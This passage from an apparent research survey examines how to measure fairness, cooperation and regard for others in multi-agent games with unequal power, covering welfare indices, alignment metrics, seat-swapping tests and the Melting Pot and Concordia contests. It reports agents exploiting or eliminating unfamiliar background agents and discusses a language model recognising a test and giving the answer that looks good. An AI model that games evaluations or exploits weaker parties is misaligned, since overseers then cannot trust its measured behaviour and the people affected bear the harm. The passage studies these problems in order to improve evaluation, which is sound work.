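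Negative returns cause a different problem, which is likely to arise in Coins and in the example game. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) explains that the coefficient can then exceed 1. It no longer measures how far an outcome is from maximum inequality, because there is no maximum if the poorest can go ever further into debt to the richest. At p = 0 in the example, the coefficient is 1.5 and equality is −0.5. If the total return is negative, the scale is reversed, so returns of −5 and −1 give an equality of 1.33, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfectly equal returns.

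The Gini coefficient becomes erratic when the agents' total return is close to zero. In the version of Coins with a high-reward and a low-reward agent, Demir and colleagues found that selfish agents converged to an average return of zero. If one such episode ended with returns of 3 and −2.9, the Gini coefficient would be 29.5.

De Battisti and colleagues review the usual repairs and find drawbacks in all of them. Their objections are stronger in a game with two seats:

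- Replacing negative returns with zero would give returns of 2 and −1 the same score as 2 and −100.
- Dropping agents with negative returns would remove the exploited player, leaving the other perfectly equal with itself.
- A correction from the 1980s keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1. With two players, one negative return and a positive total, it always equals 1, so it can't distinguish mild exploitation from severe.

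*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also reports Jain's index, the square of the sum of returns divided by n times the sum of the squared returns. The index is always between 0 and 1, but squaring removes the signs, so returns of −5 and −1 score the same as 5 and 1. For two seats, the difference between their returns is easier to interpret than any of these indices.

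### Sustainability and peace

Two of the measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced describe what happens during an episode:

sustainability = average over agents of t_i, where t_i is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward

peace = n − (total steps that agents spend in time-out) / (length of the episode)

Sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect rewards, is low if they strip the orchard early and about 500 if they harvest steadily through a 1,000-step episode. This average can't show how evenly rewards are spread over time, although Demir and colleagues describe it that way. Eating everything in the middle of the episode also gives 500, and eating only in the last hundred steps gives about 950. The measure also ignores how much each agent eats, and it is undefined for an agent that gets no reward, which is the first case a fairness test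 should detect.

Peace is the average number of agents in play, regardless of which ones are in time-out. In a two-player game, it is 1.5 if each player spends a quarter of the episode in time-out, and also if the weak player spends half the episode there and the strong player spends none. It also doesn't separate attacks on careful harvesters from hits that stop someone from taking the last apple in a patch.

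The training runs of Perolat and colleagues show that more peace isn't always better for the group. Their agents began by acting at random. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for areas with more apples and quickly learned not to fire their beams, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they wiped out the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove rivals with the beam. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up much lower.

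In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a territory, where it harvested sustainably and earned more than they did. The others depleted most of the rest of the map. A group average would obscure this difference by combining results from both areas.

### Units of reward

Adding up returns assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent. Suppose the designer records the weak player's payoffs in the example game at a tenth of their usual size. Neither player's selfish incentives change, but the sum becomes 1.9 − 0.4p, which is highest when the strong player always defects.

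The next table shows which changes to one player's payoffs can alter how a measure ranks outcomes.

| Measure | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes |
| Worst-off agent | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare, from lowest payoffs | No | No |
| Equality | Yes | Yes |

Nash welfare is the only measure that neither change affects. Stastny and colleagues note that people usually want this property because they believe one person's welfare can't be compared with another's, whereas adding welfare together requires that comparison. The drawback is that the ranking by Nash welfare stays the same even if the weak player's payoffs are ten times as large because its losses really are ten times as serious. A designer therefore has to decide whether an apple worth 1.5 represents a larger benefit or just a different scale, and should publish that decision with the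 scores.

### Scoring each seat within its own range

Demir and colleagues propose another way to make agents comparable. They rescale each agent's reward by the range of values available to it:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They developed this rescaling to improve fairness terms used in training, but it could also serve as a measure. In their example of two prisoners, one of whom gets an extra five years whatever happens, mutual cooperation gives raw payoffs of −1 and −6. After rescaling, both prisoners score 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, so the comparison no longer penalises one prisoner for the other's extra five years.

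The method works here because the repeat offender's payoffs equal the first offender's plus a constant. It would work equally well on the scaled rewards in Coins, where the standard, high-reward and low-reward agents all score 0.75 for mutual cooperation. In both cases, rescaling removes a difference unrelated to power.

A real difference in power changes the shape of a player's payoffs, and rescaling can't remove that. In the example game, the strong player's payoffs range from −1 to 2 and the weak player's from −1 to 6. After rescaling, mutual cooperation scores 2/3 for the strong player and 6/7 for the weak one. These scores are the same in the adjusted version, where mutual cooperation gives both players a raw payoff of 3, so rescaling makes an equal outcome look unequal. To equalise the rescaled scores, the strong player would have to defect against a cooperating partner in 16% of rounds.

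Demir and colleagues learn the range from experience, which adds another difficulty. They apply the formula to a running total in which older rewards gradually fade, and use the lowest and highest values seen so far as the range. An agent that has never done well has a low maximum, so reaching it counts as complete success. Single payoffs from the example game show the effect. Against a strong player that always defects, the weak player has only ever received −1 or 0. When both defect, its 0 is its highest payoff so far, so it scores 1. The strong player has received 2 in some rounds and 0 in others, so the same outcome gives it a score of 0. The deprived player therefore appears more satisfied than the player responsible. With the full ranges, mutual defection would score 1/7 for the weak player and 1/3 for the strong one.

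If a suite uses rescaled scores, it should fix each seat's range in advance, using the payoffs from the dilemma check. It should also report raw returns, because a seat's range depends partly on its power, and dividing by the range hides that effect.

### Reasonable disagreement about fairness

Some conflicts between measures would remain even with better formulas, because people can reasonably disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues make this argument for cases where separate companies or governments each train an agent without first agreeing on how the agents should divide the gains from cooperation.

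Stastny and colleagues require only that a reasonable welfare function favour Pareto-optimal outcomes and be impartial, meaning that swapping the players' labels doesn't change the score. In a symmetric game, these requirements are usually enough to identify the best outcome. For example, if two players would each prefer a different meeting place, every impartial function favours tossing a fair coin that both can see. In an asymmetric game, the sum of returns may favour one outcome, the worst-off player's return another, and Nash welfare a random choice between the two. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between agents that follow different reasonable welfare functions normative disagreement.

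This may be why the problem has attracted little attention in tests of cooperation. Cobben and colleagues found that the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare gave the same best outcomes in 90% of their scenarios, and reported only the sum in their main results. They deliberately used only symmetric games, to separate the decision to cooperate from differences in role, but a suite about unequal power needs asymmetric games.

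Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two equilibria, one with payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other with payoffs of 1 and 11. No impartial function favours the second. The same reasoning applies to the example game. If the strong player always defects against a cooperator, the payoffs are 2 and −1. An impartial function that depends only on returns gives the same score to −1 and 2, and both players would prefer the 1 and 5 of mutual cooperation to −1 and 2. A similar comparison excludes every p below 3/7. For each p from 3/7 to 1, some value of α makes that p the best choice. A strong player that defects in five rounds out of seven is therefore exploiting its partner by any of these standards, while one that defects in two out of seven may be following a defensible ideal of fairness.

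Some welfare functions also depend on what each player could have achieved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky function favours the Pareto-optimal outcome where the players' gains over their baselines are in the same ratio as the largest gains each could have made. Relative to mutual defection, those largest gains are 2 for the strong player and 6 for the weak one. The function therefore favours p = 7/9, where the weak player gains three times as much as the strong one. Adding constants to the payoffs doesn't affect it, so it favours the same p in the adjusted game, where the simpler measures all favour full cooperation.

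Stastny and colleagues also showed that such disagreements can stop trained agents from cooperating. They built an asymmetric version of Coins with two kinds of coin. The players must collect a cooperation coin together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take a disagreement coin. Always collecting cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but an agent that dislikes inequality would occasionally let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin. In the ordinary versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they were trained with the same welfare function and much worse if they were trained with different ones. One type of agent classified some of its partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the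 partner was pursuing an impartial goal.

A suite that scored agents by one welfare function would make the same mistake as that agent. Stastny and colleagues avoid it by calculating a score for each welfare function in an accepted set and keeping the highest:

score = highest value, over the accepted functions W, of (W(outcome) − W(failure)) / (best possible W − W(failure))

If the accepted welfare functions are the sum and the minimum, the strong player in the example game scores 1 when its probability of cooperating, p, is either 1 or 3/7, 0.83 at p = 0.7 and 0.17 at p = 0. This scoring is fair to agents with different ideals, but it is lenient, because a selfish agent could defect in four rounds out of seven and still get a score of 1. An agent could also follow whichever ideal suited its current role, and the score would not reveal it.

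Agents that accept several welfare functions and can switch between them have a related weakness. Stastny and colleagues trained such agents and found that they failed to coordinate only when they shared no function. But an agent willing to follow either of two functions ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In a suite, the agent in the weaker position might get less because it was accommodating, and the total payoff would not show this.

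### Reporting several measures by seat

Some researchers combine efficiency and fairness into one number. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), which tests how language models allocate tasks, multiplies one minus the Gini coefficient by the return on investment. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) uses a similar product, taken from the earlier AI Economist project, with total welfare in place of return on investment.

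Such products are convenient for ranking, but with two players the result can depend on whether the Gini coefficient uses n or n − 1. With n − 1, the product of equality and the sum is exactly twice the worst-off player's return, so it favours p = 3/7 in the example game. With n, it is halfway between that value and the sum, and favours p = 1. Even with a fixed formula, a product hides large differences. In the version with n, returns of 5 and 5 score 10, as do returns of 11 and 3.

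Reporting each seat's average return would avoid this and let readers calculate whichever welfare function they prefer. The strong seat has to be included. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* studies a principal who offers contracts to a group of agents, and points out that a principal who kept all the wealth would look fair if fairness were measured only among the agents.

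Averages by seat also show whether inequality comes from an agent's position. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents on maps with walled regions and tracked the agent that was most successful in the first 1,000 episodes. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally productive and had one entrance each, but persisted when one region was richer than the rest. Equality in a single episode could be equally low on either map, so it would not reveal this difference.

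The other measures could be split by seat in the same way. Peace by seat would be the share of the episode that each seat spends in play, along with the number of hits it makes. Demir and colleagues already report such results by type of agent. In Clean Up, reporting each seat's share of the cleaning would also help, because seats with equal returns can do very unequal amounts of work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* scores this from 0, when one agent does all the work for the public good, to 1, when every agent does the same amount.

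For each asymmetry setting, a practical report would give each seat's average return, the sum of these returns, the worst-off seat's return and Nash welfare measured from a fixed baseline. Sustainability, peace and work by seat would help explain those results. The designers should choose the units, baselines and accepted welfare functions before testing agents. Otherwise they could pick the ideal of fairness that makes a favoured agent look best.

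## Telling regard for others apart from skill and circumstance

A good result for a group is weak evidence about any one of its members. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total in the example game, but a strong player with no regard for its partner may still cooperate out of prudence or inexperience. Partners can also make an agent's selfishness harder to detect. On the Closed map of Commons Harvest, for example, a group with one greedy member can still do well. It is just as easy to mistake an agent that cares about its partners for a selfish one, because it may play badly or be grouped with players who strip the orchard.

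### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates what an agent is trying to achieve (alignment) from how well it achieves it (capability). In a delegation game, each person, or principal, leaves all decisions to one agent. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent, which describes what the agent pursues, and a payoff for each principal, which describes what that person wants.

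In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the Autobahn or a road along the beach. If a car takes the Autobahn although its passenger prefers the view, the problem is alignment. If it picks the wrong road because it can't calculate which is best, the problem is capability. Together, the cars can fail in the same two ways. They may end up in a jam because they can't plan and communicate well enough, or because each tries to keep the Autobahn to itself.

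This gives four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's, after putting both on a common scale.
- Individual capability is how close the agent comes to the best payoff it could get, starting from the worst, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that pursues the total payoff of all the agents.
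- Collective capability (CC) is how far the agents get beyond the result of selfish play, towards the highest total they could reach.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay the same. Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + D

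M is the total misalignment between agents and their principals, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. For the agents, w* is the highest possible average payoff, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average when they also make mistakes. D is a remainder that disappears if all the agents have the same goal or if the conversion is the same for every agent. The same shortfall can therefore come from misalignment, individual mistakes or poor cooperation.

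In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time in sets of 25 random games, holding the other three at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games.

These measures can mislead when power is unequal. With the scaling in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, individual alignment is 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. Suppose both principals in the example game want the highest total, but their agents are selfish. Individual alignment is then 0.21 for the strong player and 0.82 for the weak one, although both defect. The weak player looks well aligned only because its own payoff makes up most of the total. Collective alignment can mislead too, since for two selfish players it rises from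 0.14 at k = 0 to 0.30 at k = 2, although neither player has changed.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent's capability depends on its objective. A strong player that cooperates with a cooperator gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2, so its capability is 0 if it is selfish. If it gives its partner's payoff a weight above 1/6, the same choice is its best response and its capability is 1.

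Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from limited samples of play, because a group that always plays the same way doesn't show what else it could have achieved. But their samples included the agents' own payoffs. The designers of a suite know which reward an agent was trained on but not what it learned to pursue, so they have to infer its alignment from its behavior.

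### Alignment as attainable utility

A simpler approach uses attainable utility, the most that each player could get from the game. It subtracts the sum of the players' attainable utilities from the highest total they can reach together. This is 0 when one outcome is best for everybody, and it becomes more negative as the players' favourite outcomes conflict more. Sourbut and colleagues use the same gap, averaged over the players, and prove that it can't be large when collective alignment is high.

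In the example game, the highest total is 6 and the individual maximums are 4 − k and 4 + k, so the result is −2 for every k, and the measure doesn't reflect the difference in power. One very large payoff to a single player can also change the result drastically, even if that outcome will never happen. Most importantly, the measure describes the game and not the players, so a selfless player and a cheat in the same position would get the same number.

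*Open problem how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes several other proposals. One is the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −0.47 in the example game at k = 0 and −0.59 at k = 2. This is again a single number for both players. Another proposal does depend on what a player does. It holds A's strategy fixed and locates B's choice between the worst and the best that B could do for A:

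B's alignment with A = (A's payoff − A's worst payoff) / (A's best payoff − A's worst payoff)

In the example game, the measure equals B's probability of cooperating. It ignores B's own payoffs, which makes it easy to calculate, but it doesn't show why B acts as it does. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a selfish player facing a cooperator does best by cooperating, so it scores 1.

A contributor to the same discussion describes an AI that can steal from a person, gaining 2 while the person loses 10. The person can't steal back because the AI would kill them. If the person became as powerful as the AI, the two would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some theories of rational choice, both would cooperate. A measure based on the AI's decisions would then rate it as aligned, although only the person's power had changed. The contributor concludes that cooperation for strategic reasons isn't what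 people mean by alignment. A test suite therefore needs more than one game at one level of power.

### Replacing one agent at a time

The last formula suggests a practical measurement, constructed here, for games too large to list every possible choice. Keep the other agents' policies fixed and run the game three times: with the tested agent, with a selfish agent in its seat, and with a fully cooperative one. The substitution score is

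score = (others' return with the tested agent − with the selfish agent) / (others' return with the cooperative agent − with the selfish agent)

Suppose the weak player always cooperates. It gets 5 from a cooperative strong player and −1 from a selfish one. If it gets 3.2 from the tested agent, the score is (3.2 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.7. A negative score means the agent does more harm than a selfish one would. Scores above 1 are possible, especially in Clean Up, where agents trained on a common reward are poor cooperators.

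The selfish agent should be trained against the same partners. If those partners punish defection, it may learn to cooperate out of self-interest, and the tested agent then gets no credit for doing the same. When the selfish and cooperative agents have nearly the same effect on the others, the denominator is close to 0 and the seat can't be used to test regard for others.

Skill still distorts the score. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) varied regard and skill separately in the game Coins. Some agents were selfish, while others gave their own and their partner's rewards equal weight, and adding random actions made both kinds clumsier. Clumsier agents of both kinds collected fewer coins. The prosocial ones also became worse at avoiding their partner's coins, so the pair's combined return fell. Clumsiness can therefore make a caring agent look indifferent to its partner,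 and it can make a selfish agent look restrained because the agent takes fewer of its partner's coins.

Recording the tested agent's own return helps separate these cases. The next table applies the earlier estimate for Coins, with ten coins of each colour and a partner that always cooperates.

| Tested agent | Own coins taken | Partner's coins taken | Own return | Partner's return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
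| Selfish | 10 | 5 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| Cooperative | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Skilled and restrained | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Selfish and clumsy | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.6 |

The last two agents have the same score and both left their partners 9 better off, but the restrained one gave up 3 of its own return to do so, while the clumsy one lost 8. An agent whose own return is lower than both reference agents' returns is probably playing badly.

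Counting an agent's helpful actions is easier than substitution but less informative. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) uses a Social Contribution Index for Clean Up, which is roughly the number of times an agent tries to clean, divided by that number plus the apples it collects. An agent with 50 attempts and 50 apples scores 0.5. If it were worse at harvesting and collected only 10, it would score 0.83 despite doing no more for the group. The index also counts cleaning attempts that remove no pollution.

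*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) builds a method related to substitution into the agents themselves. Each agent uses counterfactual reasoning to judge how friendly a co-player is, with one network that estimates the value of joint actions and another that predicts what the co-player might do. Judging single actions is quick, but it could miss harm that builds up over many steps, as could the one-step measure of power.

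In the Alignment League Benchmark, Softmax ranked teammates by substitution. The benchmark's main metric, Value Over Replacement Policy, is the score when a candidate plays minus the average score when only other policies from the pool play. Teams are random, so an agent's rank doesn't depend on one lucky set of partners. But because teammates share the score, the metric mostly rewards skill. A suite could measure regard by keeping the random teams but scoring an agent only by its teammates' individual returns, in games where helping them lowers the agent's own return.

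*Beyond the high score* (2025) breaks a single score down further, into separate estimates of abilities such as reciprocity, forgiveness and teaching. Some of these estimates are imprecise. One team's estimate for forgiveness is 0.74, with a range from 0.55 to 0.95. Such a profile can show what an agent is able to do for others, but an agent that can reciprocate may do so only when it gains by it.

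### Estimating the weight an agent gives to others

A substitution score describes an agent's effect on others. A suite with an adjustable setting can also estimate w, the weight the agent gives to its partner's payoff. In a single round of the example game, an agent should cooperate if w is above 1/(4 + k) in the strong seat or 1/(4 − k) in the weak seat.

| k | Cooperating in the strong seat implies w above | Cooperating in the weak seat implies w above |
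|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

In the weak seat, the value of k at which an agent stops cooperating gives an estimate of w. If it cooperates at k = 1 and defects at k = 2, its w is between 1/3 and 1/2. In the strong seat, the threshold falls as k rises, so an agent with a small w starts cooperating. An agent that defects at k = 1 and cooperates at k = 2 has a w between 1/6 and 1/5. The dilemma ends at k = 3, so testing an agent in both seats can locate any w between 1/7 and 1.

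Trained agents rarely switch so cleanly. A standard way to allow for noise is to assume that

chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(wb − 1)))

where b is the benefit to the partner (4 + k or 4 − k) and β is how consistently the agent acts on its preferences. Suppose an agent at k = 2 cooperates in 80% of rounds in the strong seat and 20% in the weak seat. The formula then gives w = 1/4 and β = 2.8. The strong seat alone would not be enough, because w = 1 and β = 0.28 would also produce 80% cooperation there. An agent that acts at random cooperates half the time at every setting. Its β is 0, and its behavior contains no information about w.

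There is some evidence that trained agents have switch points. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes Q-learning agents in a survival game with an adjustable prosociality coefficient. Above 0.3, the agents did not attack one another and survived. At 0.3 and below, they began to fight, and survival dropped sharply. The researchers set the coefficient and observed the behavior, whereas a suite would have to infer an agent's prosociality from its behavior.

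Coins allows a similar estimate. When the penalties are 2 + d for the weak seat and 2 − d for the strong one, an agent should leave its partner's coin if w is above 1/(2 + d) in the strong seat or 1/(2 − d) in the weak seat. At d = 1 these thresholds are 1/3 and 1. Every coin within reach is a separate decision, so one episode provides many observations. Researchers would need to exclude cases where the agent had another reason to ignore the coin, such as a closer one of its own colour.

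These methods assume that the agent values its own rewards as the designer intended. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that assumption and estimate an agent's own preferences along with its altruism, the weight it puts on the others' average reward. With two players, that weight is w. They prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough to identify its altruism exactly, if the other members behave differently enough from one group to the other. Within one group, behavior that looks like kindness or spite could also come from an unusual taste. Changing the agent's partners changes the effect of its regard for others but not its own tastes, so only one explanation fits both groups.

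They tested this on simulated three-player games with 512 states. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, their best method had an error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. A second method did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), but it was less reliable in four-player games. In a cooking game with 3,420 states and slightly antisocial cooks, the best method's error was 0.008 with three pairings and 0.076 with one.

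Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that no position has a built-in advantage, that agents know one another's rewards, and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Moving an agent to another position changes the effects of its actions, much as changing its partners does, so it might also help with identification. Their proofs don't cover that case, and their methods have not yet scaled to games that need neural networks.

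### One policy in both seats

A simple version of this idea puts the same policy in both seats. At k = 2, a single round against a partner that can't retaliate has four possible results.

| In the strong seat | In the weak seat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Defects | w is below 1/6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | w is between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | w is above 1/2, or the agent has not learned that defecting pays |
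| Defects | Cooperates | No fixed w fits |

If the chance of another round is between 1/6 and 1/2, a selfish agent cooperates only when it is weak. An agent that does the same when partners can't retaliate may be following a habit from training, or it may care less about others when it has power over them. The second possibility would be worrying in an agent whose influence is likely to grow.

The comparison is fair only if the agent has trained in both seats and can tell which one it occupies. An agent that can't tell will behave the same way in both, so it could be mistaken for one with a w above 1/2. The designer should also use the adjusted payoffs, so that a dislike of inequality doesn't give the agent a separate reason to defect when it is strong.

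### Other explanations for an agent's conduct

When partners retaliate, an agent with little regard for others can behave like one with a lot. For example, an agent with a w of 0.1 would defect in both seats in a single round. But if its partners never cooperate again after a defection, then, taking its partner's payoffs into account, it cooperates in the strong seat when the chance of another round is at least 0.21 and in the weak seat when it is at least 0.14. If the chance is 1/3, it therefore cooperates in both seats, like an agent with a w above 1/2. To estimate w, a suite needs partners that don't react to defection, and the agent needs enough experience with them to recognise that they won't.

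Control games can help show whether an agent's behavior comes from a failure to learn. In one, helping the partner takes nothing from the agent and earns it a reward, so an agent that still doesn't help is probably unable to. In another, the partner is replaced by an object that earns no return, so taking everything harms nobody. If the agent leaves rewards behind there too, its restraint in the dilemma is probably not regard for others. Another check is to train the agent further on its own reward. If it soon starts to defect, it may have cooperated only because it had not yet learned to defect.

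An agent may also lack the information it needs to act on its regard for others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that can see their peers' actions but not their peers' rewards, and that use their own rewards to guess how the peers are faring. These guesses could be badly wrong when power is unequal. In Coins at d = 1, the strong player loses 1 when its partner takes its coin, while the weak player loses 3. A strong player with a w of 0.5 should leave its partner's coins, because half of 3 is more than the 1 it would gain. If it assumes that its partner loses only 1, as it would, it takes them. A suite should therefore show each agent the others' rewards, or at least check that the agent can predict them.

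The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent recognises the test. An agent trained from scratch in a gridworld has no outside experience to compare the test with. But a language model's training data may include discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, from which it could have learned which answer looks good. Seat reversal doesn't help, because a model can cooperate in both seats to pass the test. Designers can present the same payoffs in different stories, and place some of those stories inside longer tasks that don't look like games. If cooperation depends on the story, the model is responding to more than the payoffs. Consistent behaviour is more reassuring, but a capable model might recognise every version.

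### From games to deployment

A common objection to such tests is that an agent may behave differently in deployment than in a game. In Coins, the stakes are numbers, the rules are fixed, and the agent has few ways to cause harm. An agent could leave every coin alone and still exploit people in a very different setting.

There is some evidence of transfer in people. Psychologists describe a person's social value orientation by the weights that person gives to their own payoff and to someone else's. On a diagram with the two weights as axes, an angle of 0° is pure self-interest and 45° is equal weight. A w of 1/6 corresponds to about 9°, and a w of 1/2 to about 27°. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) cites research in which this orientation predicted both cooperation in social dilemmas and donations to charity. But people bring a lifetime of habits to a laboratory game,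 whereas a policy trained only in Coins has no habits from elsewhere and can't act anywhere else. Its score is therefore better evidence about the training method than about any future system.

The objection also weakens conclusions drawn from restraint much more than those drawn from exploitation. If a skilled agent knowingly exploits a weak partner for a small gain, its training has failed to prevent exploitation in at least one case, and a developer would need a good reason to expect better elsewhere. Restraint in the same game is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere, because it may have learned only a rule about coins.

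Deployment also differs from a game in that nobody knows the returns of the people affected. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating what people want, arguing that preferences change and that behavior doesn't fully reveal them. A substitution score could follow their approach by comparing how many goals other people can reach with the tested agent present and with a reference agent in its place. Before relying on this version where returns are unknown, designers could calculate it alongside the ordinary score in a gridworld and check whether the two rank agents the same way.

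A suite can directly test whether an estimate of w transfers between games. Suppose an agent's choices in the example game suggest a w of 0.4. In Coins at d = 1, the agent should leave its partner's coins in the strong seat, where the threshold is 1/3, and take them in the weak seat, where the threshold is 1. There is little reason to trust such predictions in deployment if they fail between two games with almost the same payoffs. If they hold across games that look and play differently, the estimate probably reflects something more general than a habit learned in one environment.

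## A procedure for comparing agents

A comparison between agents is fair only if all of them face the same games, seats and partners, and if the designers choose these before seeing any results. The procedure below combines steps from several published protocols:

1. Fix the environments, the asymmetry settings, the measures and the number of training runs. Set some settings and partners aside for the final test.
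2. Train each method several times from scratch, with every policy learning in both the strong and the weak seat.
3. Freeze the policies, so that nothing they meet in the test changes them.
4. Seat each policy among background populations that it did not meet in training.
5. Run every combination of policy, seat, setting and background population for the same number of episodes.
6. Score each seat separately.
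7. Aggregate the scores, first over the episodes of each trained policy and then over the separate training runs.

At the second step, the designer decides whether to train a separate policy for each setting or one policy for all of them. Training separate policies lets the designer see what agents learn at each level of inequality. With a single policy that can observe the setting, the designer can see whether an agent treats its partner differently as the agent's power changes, and can also test it in settings left out of training. A single policy also takes less training time. With five training methods, ten runs of each and five settings of Coins, separate policies would take 250 training runs, or about a month at SocialJax's reported speed. Single policies would take 50 runs, or about six days, if each run still needed only a billion steps.

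### Melting Pot's test procedure

The third, fourth and fifth steps follow the protocol that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* introduced. The agents under test are the focal agents, and the fixed agents around them are the background agents. Developers can train in the environment as much as they like, but they have no access to the background agents. The main score counts only the m focal agents:

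focal per-capita return = (sum of the focal agents' returns) / m

The tests vary the proportion of focal agents because an agent may have to behave well both in a minority and in a majority. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, whose manufacturer can't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. In a third mode, universalization, copies of a single policy fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. One group of agents did well together in a game about chemical reactions but badly in this mode, because some of them had learned specialised jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

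To build a background agent, the designers decide how it should behave and then reward it for the matching events in the game. They can also combine several learned behaviors with a simple script. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning. Before using an agent, they check its behavior in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents.

The same method could provide a suite with both partners that always cooperate and partners that retaliate. Comparing a policy's behavior with each type would show how much of its cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation.

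Agapiou and colleagues added unequal roles to this protocol in version 2.0. A function takes a list of roles, such as one parent and one child, and returns a game with a place for each. Developers submit a population of agents for every role, and the test fills each focal place with an agent trained for that role. In the researchers' experiments, each agent kept the same role throughout training, so these agents can't be used to test how a policy behaves when it moves from a weak role to a strong one. A suite for that purpose would need every policy to be trained in both roles. It would also need a separate score for each role, because the per-capita return averages over roles.

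### Agents trained for the group

The first Melting Pot experiments compared three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that trained on the group's average return. The prosocial agents usually did worse in the tests. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. The difficulty of learning from a shared reward may also have lowered their scores.

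This result concerns the focal agents' own returns. The background agents did better, on average, when they played with prosocial agents. That benefit matters at least as much as the loss for a test of alignment, but Melting Pot's main ranking measures only the loss. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' average return but slightly increased inequality among them, probably because only some found a prosocial agent to exploit.

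The second version supports the general finding but not all of the details. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two maps of Commons Harvest. Stag Hunt was one of the games where they had earlier failed with strangers. The algorithm that had come last of the three now came first, and Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a normalisation layer that the previous winner already had. The first set of experiments used one training run per environment and the second used three, both too few to rank training methods reliably.

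### Two contests

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, in which more than 100 teams took part. The teams prepared agents for four games, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. In the final, agents from 23 teams played 51 scenarios that the teams had not been able to inspect, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

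Many of the leading teams did well at the expense of the unfamiliar background agents, whose returns were often low when the focal agents' returns were high. One video shows two focal agents eliminating the only background agent and then sharing the territory. The problem was worst among hand-written policies. The winning entry was hand-written and included a function for telling focal players from background players. The organisers had expected learning agents, which they assumed would not exploit that difference.

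The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few games and did badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have ranked the teams on each game and used several measures of welfare. A more robust average would not have been enough. When the researchers discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, the order of the teams stayed the same, because the main measure still left out the background agents.

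*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar contest for language-model agents. In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a game master decides what happens. The scenarios include haggling over fruit, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and deciding whether to strike against a boss. All 25 final entries used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they differed only in the code around it.

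The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants had scored much higher during development, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the scenarios they knew. The model dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

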